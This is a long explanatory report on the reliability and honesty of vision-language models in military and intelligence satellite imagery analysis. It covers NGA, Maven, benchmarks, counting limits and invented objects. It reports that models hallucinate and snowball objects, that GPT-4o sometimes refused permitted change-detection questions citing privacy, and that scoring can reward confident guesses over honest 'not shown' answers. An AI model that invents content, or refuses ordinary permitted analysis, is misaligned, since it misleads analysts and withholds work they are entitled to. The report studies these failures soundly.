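# Reliability and honesty of vision-language models in intelligence imagery analysis

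## Imagery analysis and the models now used in it

Imagery analysis is the work of finding out what is happening on the ground from pictures taken by satellites, aircraft and drones. Imagery analysts are trained to interpret these pictures and report what they show. Governments use the reports to warn of attacks and choose targets, while relief agencies, companies and journalists use them to follow floods, building sites and wars. Since about 2023, a new kind of software called a vision-language model has been able to attempt part of this work. It takes an image and a question, such as what is on a runway, and writes an answer in ordinary prose. The answers are usually fluent, but how reliable they are depends on what the image can show and how the model turns pixels into words.

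### What an analyst does with one image

An analyst studying a satellite image of a military airfield first identifies the objects in it, such as aircraft, which can be recognized as fighters by their wingspan and tail, and a fuel truck beside them. The analyst then compares the image with earlier ones, because twelve fighters on the tarmac are normal at a base that always has twelve but a change at a base that had none on Monday. The analyst uses the change and any other available intelligence to infer activity, perhaps that a squadron has moved in and is getting ready to fly. Finally, the analyst writes a report for someone who will probably never look at the image.

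The main American agency for this work is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), part of the Defense Department. In a public conversation in late 2024, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had about 16,000 people and was responsible for targeting, warning and safety of navigation. In targeting, analysts produce a "positive identification", which tells a commander how confident they are that an object is military and, above all, not civilian. NGA's analysts also record what they see as "structured observations" in a set format, and they label objects in images to train software.

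What an analyst can identify depends first on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. An F-22 fighter is about 19 metres long and 13.5 metres across the wings. At a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, which is common for the sharper commercial satellites, the aircraft fills roughly 63 by 45 pixels and its outline is clear. At 3 metres it fills about 6 by 5 pixels, and a trained analyst can tell little more than that the object is the size of an aircraft.

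Images also differ by sensor. Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Reading SAR images is a separate skill because they do not look like photographs. Brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects the pulse back to the sensor, so metal vehicles and the corners of buildings appear bright, while smooth tarmac and calm water appear black. Tall structures seem to lean towards the sensor.

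Suppose the image shows a long building at the edge of the airfield. "A building about 60 metres long with wide doors at one end" is an observation that anyone can check by measuring again. Calling it "a missile store" is an inference, which the image alone can rarely confirm. Earth banks around the building, a double fence, or an image from last spring with a missile transporter at the door would support the inference. A careful report keeps the two kinds of statement apart, because the reader may know something that overturns the inference but not the observation. When software writes the description, many of its errors occur in the step from observation to inference.

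Software is still attractive because there are too many images for analysts to look through, and the objects they look for are tiny. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's own account of its programmes, says the amount of data could triple over five to ten years. Whitworth compared the task with that of an airport camera, where a willing traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the view. His agency looks for objects that fill two hundred-thousandths of a percent, a figure he said he had deliberately made imprecise. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an image of a billion pixels covers a square about 9.5 kilometres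 on a side, and an object of that relative size would fill 200 pixels, a patch about 14 pixels wide and 14 high.

### How the software gets from pixels to words

A vision-language model has three parts. The first, an image encoder, divides the picture into a grid of squares, often 14 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers that represents its edges, its textures and some of its surroundings. A 336 × 336 pixel picture yields 24 × 24 = 576 lists. Whitworth's target, at full resolution, would fill about one square. A whole satellite scene is far too big for the grid, so the software must first shrink it or cut it into tiles. The second part, usually a much smaller network, converts the lists into the format a language model uses for words. The third part is the language model itself, which receives the converted lists followed by the words of the question as a single sequence.

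Then it writes. The language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and calculates again. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words.) The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | image, question) = P(word 1 | image, question) × P(word 2 | word 1, image, question) × …

Each factor depends on the image, the question and the words already written. The model has also learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. After "parked along the runway are several", the word "aircraft" is likely whatever the image shows. The basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the image. Some current models can crop and enlarge parts of an image before they answer, which gives them better visual input, but they still generate the answer one word at a time.

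An object detector only marks and labels objects in an image, usually with boxes and scores. For the airfield, it outputs a list containing "aircraft" with a score of 0.91 and "truck" with a score of 0.64, each with four numbers that define its box. The user sets a threshold, say 0.5, and sees only the boxes that score above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives (reports of things that are not there) and more false negatives (failures to report things that are there). Most detectors can label only a fixed list of categories, a limitation that vendors of the newer models stress. In *The Future of Geospatial AI, Now* (2026), the satellite company Vantor's account of its own product, a senior director points out that a detector cannot find a type of object it was not trained on.

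Detectors make many mistakes, but a reviewer can check a detection by looking inside its box, and might see a fuel truck labeled as a missile launcher. A sentence such as "the base appears to be preparing for a deployment" doesn't identify any particular part of the image. To check it, the reviewer has to work out which objects would make it true and then look for them, which is most of the work of the original analysis.

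A text chatbot is a language model that receives only words. It can discuss an airfield at length from reports or a detector's list of objects, but it has no access to any image. If the detector misclassified a fuel truck as a launcher, the chatbot will reason as if it were a launcher. Most leading chatbots now accept images too, so a product's name does not show whether it is being used as a text chatbot or a vision-language model. That depends on whether the user gives it an image or only text, such as a table of detections.

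Engineers also chain different kinds of model together. *GeoVision Labeler* (2025) describes a system for sorting satellite images in places where few labelled examples exist. A vision-language model first writes a description of each image, and a text-only language model then assigns the description to one of the user's categories. A person can read the description between the two steps. But the second model does not receive the image, so if the first describes a warehouse that isn't there, the second treats it as real.

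### Misreport, hallucination and honesty

From here on, "misreport" means any statement a model makes about an image that the image does not support, whatever the cause. "Hallucination" means a misreport in which the model describes something that contradicts the image or is absent from it. People use "hallucination" for almost any mistake an AI system makes, but this work needs a narrower term because different kinds of mistake call for different remedies.

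If a model writes that two cranes stand beside the long building, and there are no cranes, that is a hallucination. If it writes that the building is a missile store, and the image shows only a long building, that is a misreport, even if the building later turns out to store missiles, because nothing in the image supported the claim. A description that leaves out a truck contains a false negative but not necessarily a misreport, whereas the statement "there are no vehicles in the area" would be both.

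In this report, a model's output is honest if it contains only claims the model has evidence for and acknowledges when there is no evidence. This definition does not depend on intentions, so a model can fail to meet it without being deceitful. For the airfield, "A long building; the image does not show its use" is an honest answer. "A missile store" sounds more impressive, and a customer comparing two products in a demonstration might well prefer the one that gives this answer, even though the image does not support it.

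### What NGA uses, and what it plans

There is less public information about who uses which kind of system than headlines suggest. News reports tend to call all of these systems "AI".

The record shows that NGA uses many object detectors. Whitworth told his audience in 2024 that everyone had heard of ChatGPT and language models, which work with text, but that his agency specialised in "something a little bit different": computer vision, the recognition of objects in images. The agency took over the image side of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, in January 2023. NGA reports that its part of Maven has generated millions of labels and supplies large volumes of detections to military commands. It also lists among its successes models that match or exceed human accuracy. It gives no figures for this claim, which covers detection, classification and tracking but not written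 descriptions.

In its public statements, NGA describes models that answer questions about images as something it plans to use. Whitworth told a defence intelligence conference that the agency wanted to ask its software questions about a place and get answers that were "multimodal in context", according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. "Multimodal" means combining text with images or other data, so his request fairly describes a vision-language model. The agency's own page also describes AI "reasoning and search features" in the future tense. Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who took over in November 2025, promised a framework for an "AI first organization" in a speech in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026) reports that she said AI would handle volume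 and pattern recognition, while people would still answer the question "What does this actually mean?" That division is close to the one between observing and inferring, but a vision-language model produces both kinds of statement by the same procedure. In July the agency was asking companies for ideas about future analytic technologies, with replies due on 10 August, according to Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*.

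Vantor already offers Google's Earth AI models, including vision-language models, in a form that runs on classified networks with no outside connection. It describes analysts asking why several vessels left port at the same time, but names no agency as a customer. Vantor also uses the term "vision-language model" more broadly than the definition above, since none of the components it names writes prose. OWL-ViT takes a phrase and returns boxes around matching objects, SigLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, and masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of images. Vantor says it is adding "reasoning" systems on top, but does not say which model would answer the question about the vessels, or from what evidence. An image can show that the ships have left, but inferring why usually requires other sources. Vantor also says that in one demonstration the system named the exact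 aircraft models aboard ships at a naval gathering with no prior training on them, but does not say how many it named wrongly.

### Maven and the role of Claude

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the software platform that grew out of Project Maven. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Its use grew quickly during the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

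Public evidence suggests that Maven's image-analysis component is an object detector. CSIS describes computer-vision models that find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. A person reviews the label and can then use the same screen to compare aircraft or weapons for a strike.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, and Claude then powered the platform's language features. CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, lists question-answering assistants, a tool for analysing uploaded documents, and a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A former NGA technology chief for Maven described language models taking in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models and looking for patterns over time. In an example that Palantir published in March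 2026, an outside AI system detects objects, Maven takes in the detections, and a language model uses the list of detections to answer users' plain-English queries.

Other accounts are consistent with this. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compared Claude's role to that of a chatbot sitting "on top" of existing software, with no link to weapons.

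These accounts describe a language model that handles text, with detectors running before it. None of them describes Claude reading images in Maven, but that does not rule it out, because Claude accepts images and a document that a user uploads may contain some. Outside the military, one company, the satellite operator Planet Labs, said in March 2025 that it planned to have Claude analyse its daily images of the Earth, as Reim reported in *Planet To Use Anthropic's Language Model To Analyze Satellite Imagery*. RSPSoc's *AI Capabilities to Turn Geospatial Satellite Imagery*, a notice from a British remote-sensing society, says that this included "complex visual information". The announcement came with no results.

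Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users were trying newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael said users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but he did not compare the models' accuracy. A BBC report in October, carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), found that the whole department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change matters for reliability because each model makes different kinds of errors.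 In March, Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones.

### MizarVision

The Chinese company MizarVision became known early in 2026 for publishing satellite images of American forces with the equipment labelled. According to Chomsky's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*, some of the images appeared shortly before the strikes on Iran began. They reportedly showed F-22s at Israel's Ovda air base, support aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and the carrier Gerald R. Ford leaving Souda Bay in Crete. Officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the company's data to plan missile and drone attacks.

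The labels on equipment suggest an object detector, as does Chomsky's description of models "designed to automatically identify military equipment and activity". OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, files the case under object detection, but software generated the entry's text, so it adds little evidence. Neither the company's method nor the source of its images is public. The images may come from China's Jilin-1 satellites or from Western sellers such as Planet and Airbus. The labels may be based partly on the tracking signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, which analysts believe the company uses, and people may have corrected the labels before release. A correct "F-22" label on a published image is therefore poor evidence of what any model could identify from that image alone.

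### What is secret

Most information about the military systems is secret. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published which model versions now run in Maven, whether any of them receives images, or how often their statements are wrong. NGA has a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models, but it has released no error rates for the detectors it supplies. The public may also be getting less information than before. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after President Trump ordered the Pentagon's AI office rebranded as the SIO, outside experts urged it to tell the public as much as it had under its old name. Almost all existing measurements come from researchers who test commercial and open models on publicly available images.

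## What a model can and cannot make out in an overhead image

Software usually discards most of the image data in a large satellite scene before a vision-language model answers a question about it. Suppose a scene is 30,000 pixels wide and covers 9 kilometres, at a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. A truck 12 metres long and 2.4 metres wide measures 40 pixels by 8. If the software shrinks the scene to 1,500 pixels across, each pixel covers 6 metres of ground, so the truck is 2 pixels long and less than half a pixel wide, and its colour blends into the tarmac. The model may still answer that trucks are parked there, since similar places often have trucks. That answer is a misreport even if the trucks exist, because the pixels the model received don't support it.

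Software shrinks images to limit the number of tokens, the items in the sequence that the language model processes. Each token is either a fragment of a word or one of the lists of numbers from the image encoder. Every token takes memory and computing time, so developers cap the number. With squares 14 pixels on a side, a picture of 1,500 × 1,500 pixels becomes about 11,400 tokens, and the full scene, if it is square, would become 4.6 million. Some models merge neighbouring squares into one token, which reduces the number of tokens but makes each one cover more ground.

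A vision-language model takes in a few million pixels per image, according to *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A scene 10,000 pixels wide therefore shrinks at least fivefold on each side, and a car that was 15 pixels long shrinks to two or three. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a public set of questions about large aerial images, using pictures of 4 million pixels. It answered 74% of the questions about position and 64% of those about colour correctly. Other researchers had reported 56% and 48% for the same model on the same questions, a difference that Deng and colleagues attribute mainly to image size. A published accuracy score therefore depends partly on how the images were resized, which a buyer may never be told.

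### Tiles and zooming

The alternative is to cut the scene into tiles and keep every pixel. The 30,000-pixel scene makes 400 tiles of 1,500 pixels, each covering 450 metres of ground on a side. The tiles still take 4.6 million tokens in total, and the model answers for each one separately, without seeing the rest of the scene. A tile may show aircraft but not the runway that would explain them, and a ship that lies across a border appears in two tiles. Errors also add up across tiles. If a model wrongly reports a missile launcher in 2% of empty tiles, it will report eight launchers on average in an empty scene.

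Engineers often combine the two methods. To draft captions for very large images, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *XLRS-Bench*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine sub-images for detail and a shrunken copy of the whole image to show what no single sub-image contained, such as a river running between a wetland and a city. Captioning 1,000 images this way cost over $2,000, and GPT-4o still made so many mistakes in counting and reasoning that people had to correct the drafts.

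Zooming takes less computation because the model, or software around it, picks a promising region from the shrunken view and enlarges only that region. This works when the shrunken view gives a hint of where to look. The truck that vanished at 6 metres per pixel gives no hint, although the car park around it might.

*UHR-Micro* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting large images to Qwen3-VL-8B. The test has 11,072 questions on 1,212 images averaging 4,800 × 3,200 pixels, and the objects in question fill about 0.01% of the image. On locating an object from a simple description, the model scored 16% with the whole image, 9% with a copy shrunk to 1,024 pixels, and 48% with a 640-pixel crop around the target. The 48% is an upper bound, because the researchers had to know where the target was to make the crop. The higher score with the crop suggests that much of the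 difficulty is in finding the object.

When Ni and colleagues searched the entire image blindly with a fixed moving window, the model's score for counting over the whole image rose from 23% to 33%, but its average over all tasks did not change. They call the underlying problem a "resolution illusion", meaning that a larger input contains more detail but the model may not use it. For example, InternVL3.5-8B, another small open model, averaged 23.1% with the full image and 22.8% with the shrunken one.

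### Why the view from above is hard

General models learn mostly from ordinary photographs taken near the ground, where a truck's wheels, cab and profile are visible. From above, a truck looks like a pale rectangle, as does a shipping container or the roof of a shed. Objects in ordinary photographs also tend to appear upright, whereas an aircraft in an overhead image can point in any direction.

Targets also tend to be much smaller in overhead images than in everyday photographs. Ni and colleagues report that the target in a well-known test on everyday photographs usually measures about 70 × 70 pixels and fills 1.6% of the picture, compared with about 0.01% in their own test. Overhead objects also crowd together, so one view of a port may hold hundreds of nearly identical containers. The images in *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) range from 5 centimetres to 30 metres per pixel,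 so an object 40 pixels long could be 2 metres or 1.2 kilometres long. Unless the user states the scale, the model has to infer it from the content of the image.

Many satellites record infrared bands as well as visible colours, but most vision-language models accept only the three channels of a colour photograph. The supplement to *GEOBench-VLM* describes a workaround that packed the bands of the European Sentinel-2 satellites into three channels. GPT-4o and the older Qwen2-VL did much worse on these images than on ordinary colour ones, especially at naming crops.

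Extra training on overhead images has helped less than one might expect. When Fu and colleagues asked models which kind of sensor had produced an image, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time and GeoChat, a model adapted to satellite images in 2023, was right 30% of the time. GeoChat is much smaller and older than GPT-4o, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training, but most of the other specialised models they tested also did worse than the general ones.

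### Four benchmarks and their limits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which lets researchers compare models. Most of this section draws on four benchmarks. *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) is a broad test assembled from existing datasets. *XLRS-Bench* (Wang and colleagues) uses very large images. *OmniEarth* (Fu and colleagues) includes unpublished images from China's Jilin-1 satellites, which are less likely to have been in models' training data. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, is built entirely from radar scenes.

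| Benchmark | Design | Models | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEOBench-VLM (Danish and colleagues) | 31 tasks, over 10,000 checked questions, mostly with five options | 13, including GPT-4o | 41.7%, LLaVA-OneVision (guessing: 20%) |
| XLRS-Bench (Wang and colleagues) | 1,400 images averaging 8,500 × 8,500 pixels; 16 tasks; 32,389 questions with up to four options | 10, including GPT-4o | 39.8% in English (CogVLM2), 41.1% in Chinese (Qwen2-VL) |
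| OmniEarth (Fu and colleagues) | 9,275 images from over 400 cities; 28 tasks; 44,210 questions and instructions | 19, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-VL | Scores by task only |
| XLSAR-Bench (Jiang and colleagues) | 405 radar scenes averaging 7,153 × 7,153 pixels; ten tasks; 14,250 multiple-choice questions | 8, including GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-flash | 67.5% in English, 70.2% in Chinese, both GLM-5.3-flash |

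The first three use models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the models in GEOBench-VLM and XLRS-Bench date from 2024 or before. The strongest current models may do considerably better on them. Only XLSAR-Bench includes newer hosted models (ones that run on the developer's own computers), namely OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their names suggest that both are lighter versions rather than flagships, so their scores may also understate what the best current models can do.

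A high score may also not show that a model can read the image. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (MLLM is another name for a vision-language model), gave a small text chatbot the reasoning questions from XLRS-Bench without the images. It answered 51.6% correctly, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o, which had the images. The wording of the questions and options evidently revealed a good deal about the answers. Dang and colleagues then wrote a replacement test, removing or rewriting questions that text chatbots could answer without the image. All fourteen models they tested did poorly on it.

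### Describing the scene

Models do best on questions about the whole of a modest-sized image. In OmniEarth, GPT-4o named the type of land cover correctly 89% of the time. In GEOBench-VLM, it answered 71% of questions about scenes correctly, while EarthDial, a model trained for satellite images, answered 77% correctly. Nearly all 13 models recognised a stadium and a solar farm, but all except one labelled a ferry terminal a harbour.

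On the very large images of XLRS-Bench, no model got half of the land-use questions right. On questions about spotting anomalies or predicting risks, such as a landslide above a town, eight of the ten models scored 68% to 77%, and the other two scored below 40%. Wang and colleagues concluded that models can still do this kind of abstract reasoning on compressed images because it needs little local detail. The result of Dang and colleagues suggests another explanation, that many of these answers did not depend on the image.

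Free descriptions are harder to score than multiple-choice answers. Researchers usually compare the model's caption with one written or corrected by people, using a formula that rewards similar wording or meaning. Changing "nine ships" to "three ships" barely lowers the score. In GEOBench-VLM, the model with the best caption score, Sphinx, answered only 22% of the scene questions correctly, barely above guessing. A good caption score is therefore weak evidence that a description is true, which matters because these models give users fluent descriptions. The next section covers how often those descriptions contain invented objects, which is measured separately.

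### Counting

*Good at captioning, bad at counting*, a 2024 study, found that OpenAI's GPT-4V described overhead images well but counted the objects in them poorly. GEOBench-VLM found much the same in later models. Each of its counting questions offered the true number and four others, 20% and 40% above and below it. The best model, LLaVA-OneVision, chose correctly 44% of the time, and GPT-4o 40%. One image showed 86 vehicles, and the options were 52, 69, 86, 103 and 120. All 13 models chose either 69 or 103.

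Two years later, counting is still a weak point, but researchers understand the failure better. Deng and colleagues cut 960 crops from aerial images in which people had marked every car, truck, ship or storage tank, and asked vision-language models to count one kind of object in each crop. Qwen3-VL-8B was roughly right on average up to about five objects. Beyond that, it undercounted by a growing margin, and many of its answers were round numbers. For a crop with 33 small vehicles, it answered 10. Above 160 objects, it missed 57% on average. All eight open models in the study showed the same pattern, and most began to undercount between six and ten objects.

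Deng and colleagues call this limit the counting horizon. Past it, a simple formula describes the average answer to a view with *n* objects:

answer ≈ a × n^γ

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the estimates are a = 1.36 and γ = 0.76. Because γ is below 1, the model's count grows more slowly than the true number, and 100 vehicles produce a count of about 45. If the view is divided into four quarters with 25 vehicles each, the formula gives about 16 per quarter, or 63 in total. Dividing each quarter into four again raises the total to about 88.

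Splitting an image into tiles can inflate the count because the models report objects in empty tiles, on average between 0.8 and 2.4 depending on the model. When Deng and colleagues laid a 4 × 4 grid over views with only one or two objects, Qwen3-VL-8B's total was 2.6 times the true number. They therefore split a view only if the first answer exceeds five, or if it is zero and the view had been shrunk. This avoids inflating the count in sparse scenes, but the counts are still unreliable. On a fresh set of crops, 27% of single-view answers were within a fifth of the true number. Splitting by this rule raised that to 35% but took about ten times as many calls to the model, and the plain grid reached 37%.

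How many objects a model can count reliably also depends on the image. In drone images, where each object covers more pixels, the same model's average error stayed within 15% up to 40 objects. In aerial crops 2,048 pixels wide, it undercounted no matter how many objects there were. An analyst could therefore test a model on images with known counts from the same sensor before relying on it for new ones.

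Three object detectors that accept any phrase as a category did worse in this study, with counts within a fifth of the true number in only 12% to 18% of the same crops. These are general-purpose detectors, so the result does not apply to those that armed forces train on a fixed list of military objects.

In a popular benchmark that Deng and colleagues examined, each counting question includes the option that the image does not show the number. This option is correct for 5 of 1,226 questions, yet the models they tested chose it for between 18% and 57%. When they removed it, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 25% to 36%. If the cars had disappeared when the software shrank the image, "not shown" accurately described the picture the model received, but the scoring rewards a guess over that honest answer.

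### Saying where things are

To test location, researchers ask the model to draw a box around an object and compare it with the correct box. They usually divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and count a result of at least 0.5 as correct. This threshold is strict for small objects. The truck from the start of this section measures 40 pixels by 8. If the model draws a box of the right size but shifts it 3 pixels across the truck's width, the two boxes share 200 pixels out of the 440 they cover, which gives 0.45 and fails. In the shrunken scene, one pixel stands for 20 original ones, so a model would have to place the box to within a fraction of a pixel.

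No model in XLRS-Bench placed even 0.5% of its boxes correctly. The OmniEarth results are more informative because the images are smaller. Asked to pick out one object among several from a description, GLM-4.6V drew an acceptable box 63% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 61%, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o correctly answered 75% of the questions about how objects lie relative to one another, so its poor boxes may partly reflect a lack of training in writing coordinates. Whatever the cause, a claim with a misplaced box is as hard for a reviewer to check as a claim with no box.

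Models are also unreliable at judging directions. Some of Ni and colleagues' questions mark two objects with coloured rectangles and ask which direction one is from the other. When Deng and colleagues ran these questions on Qwen3-VL-8B, it got about two thirds right. They got better results when the model located the objects and ordinary geometry was used to calculate the direction from their boxes. This raised the score on XLRS-Bench's spatial questions by 10.5 percentage points. The best model scored 37% on OmniEarth's measurements of quantities such as distance and area, which an analyst's software could calculate in the same way.

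### Comparing dates

Given images from two dates, a vision-language model usually encodes each one separately and processes the two sets of tokens one after the other. This process does not line up the same building in both images, and low sun or fresh snow can change far more pixels than a new vehicle does.

Models have scored poorly on questions about change between dates, though the models tested are older ones. One XLRS-Bench task is to identify how the number of objects in a region changed between two dates. Qwen2-VL answered 46% of these questions correctly in English and GPT-4o 22%, partly because GPT-4o sometimes refused, citing privacy or harmful content. On GEOBench-VLM's questions about changes in farm ponds, the best model scored 21%, while guessing would score 20%. Every model that Danish and colleagues compared classified land use better with images from a series of dates than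 with a single image, but the results for naming crops were slightly worse with the series.

OmniEarth tests the comparison more directly by having models outline the pixels that changed. Their outlines overlapped with the correct ones by at most 13%. The models' written descriptions of change were more convincing than this low overlap would suggest, and Fu and colleagues found that models could often produce plausible descriptions from the text of the question alone.

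Construction suits the study of activity over time because it moves through visible stages. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset made for IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, in which people had labelled building sites as no activity, site preparation, active construction or finished. Ramirez and colleagues matched the labels with Sentinel-2 images, cut out 21,837 pictures of individual sites, and turned the labels into questions and answers. They then paired pictures of the same site from different dates, which gave about 2.3 million examples for training a model to say what had changed and which image came first. Each picture has a marker such as "Image 1" and may also carry its date, because the model has no other way to tell that two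 blocks of tokens come from different times.

The paper describes the data and the training method but reports no scores. Its large number of image pairs overstates the variety of the data, because a site with 250 pictures yields 31,125 pairs, while many sites have only one or a few pictures. Among the phase labels with usable images, 65% are "active construction", so a model that always gave that answer would look fairly accurate. The pictures have a ground sample distance of 10 metres, which is fine enough to track cleared ground and large roofs but not trucks.

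Ramirez and colleagues hope for outputs such as "this completed building is likely a data center", which combines an observation with an inference. The images may show that the building is complete, but identifying it as a data center depends on details such as cooling units and power lines, few of which are visible at 10 metres per pixel. The labels do include "unknown" for phases that people could not determine, which at least gives a model examples of declining to answer.

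### Radar

Besides making buildings appear to lean and tarmac look black, radar produces speckle, a grainy pattern that can hide small objects or look like them. In large radar scenes, many different targets appear as similar bright spots.

XLSAR-Bench is valuable because it tests newer models and compares them with people. Jiang and colleagues had 20 experts, in two groups, answer the multiple-choice questions. The experts averaged between 70% and 100% on each task and did worst at counting objects across a whole scene. The models' scores in English were as follows.

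| Task | Questions | GLM-5.3-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specified object | 6,973 | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| Relative position of two objects | 1,654 | 59.5% | 47.7% |
| Count within a marked region | 3,264 | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| Land use within a marked region | 395 | 48.4% | 52.7% |
| Count across the whole scene | 747 | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Count with several conditions | 1,082 | 39.5% | 38.3% |
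| Land use across the whole scene | 135 | 15.6% | 25.9% |

GLM-5.3-flash's overall score of 67.5% pools all questions, almost half of which belong to the easiest task. If every task counted equally, its average would be 49% and GPT-6.1-sol's 48%. Both models can name an object that the question has already singled out. But an analyst usually starts with a whole, unmarked scene, and on such scenes both models fall well short of the experts. Whole-scene land use is an especially strict test because a question can have several correct options and the model must choose exactly those.

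Even the low counting scores should be read with caution. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, scored 45.5% at counting across the scene, higher than both newer models. Jiang and colleagues explain that the answer options are broad ranges, so a rough estimate can be correct. But LLaVA-1.5 got exactly the same score in English and Chinese, and GeoChat matched it in Chinese. This would happen if both models chose the same option every time.

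The newer models differ widely in how well they locate a described target. GPT-6.1-sol drew an acceptable box for 10% of targets and GLM-5.3-flash for 0.2%, although GLM-5.3-flash scored higher on the multiple-choice questions. None of the open models exceeded 0.1%. Matching a radar image with an ordinary one of the same place seems easier. In OmniEarth, GPT-4o chose the correct radar tile, or recognised that none matched, 73% of the time.

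Training on radar images sharply raises scores on some tasks, but not all. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on shrunken copies of whole scenes and tested it on scenes it had not trained on. Its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 34% to 75%, higher than either hosted model's. Some of that gain could come from learning which answers are common in questions of this kind, which testing the model without the images would reveal. The boxes it drew did not improve. Their average overlap with the correct boxes was 0.14% before training and 0.13% after.

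## Invented objects and misread scenes

In most of the tests described so far, a model picks from answers that a researcher has written. When a model writes freely, it can also describe things that aren't in the image, such as a bridge over a river that has none. Researchers have classified and counted these errors and tried several remedies, each of which works in part. Most of the measurements come from small open models or from hosted models that are a year or more old.

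### Kinds of error

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations in overhead images by whether they concern particular objects or the whole image. A model can report an object that is absent, give a real object the wrong colour, shape or position, or misstate how two objects relate. On an airfield, it might report a crane that does not exist, describe a white fuel truck as green, or describe a hangar as longer than its neighbour when it is shorter.

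Errors about the whole image matter more here than in everyday photography because sensors and scales vary so much. A model can misjudge the sensor type or the resolution, or misread the scene, for instance by taking a railway station for a factory. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples uses a panchromatic image, which records only overall brightness and appears in shades of grey. When asked whether the image was panchromatic or colour, the model said it was colour. It also said there were ten buildings when asked what was in the lower right corner, which contained farmland.

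Zhou and colleagues attribute the second error to the first. A model that mistakes a grey image for a colour one doesn't allow for the missing colour, so it can take rectangular fields for roofs. This explanation is plausible, but the two answers alone don't prove it. A better test would be to tell the model which sensor took the image and see whether it still reported buildings.

False colour can also lead models to misread a scene. Many overhead images display infrared light as red, which makes healthy plants look red. In *Segmentation-driven statistics-aware workflow for detailed scene description of UAV images*, Parulekar and Ramiya gave such an image to Florence-2, a small Microsoft model, which described the red trees as autumn foliage. A reader who trusted that description could misdate the image by months.

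Errors also spread within a single answer. When VHM, a model built for overhead images, began an answer about a non-existent bridge with "Yes", it then gave the number of bridges and their locations. Zhou and colleagues call this snowballing. The extra detail all follows from the wrong "Yes", but it makes the claim more convincing.

### Why models invent things

The best-supported cause of invented objects is the language model's tendency to complete familiar combinations. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a test on everyday photographs, such as ones showing a dining table but no person, cup or bottle. The model frequently reported the missing objects because they so often accompany tables in text. *HII-DPO* (2026) reports that whole settings can have the same effect, leading the model to report an object even after researchers have removed it from the picture. An empty runway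 could similarly lead a model to report aircraft that aren't there.

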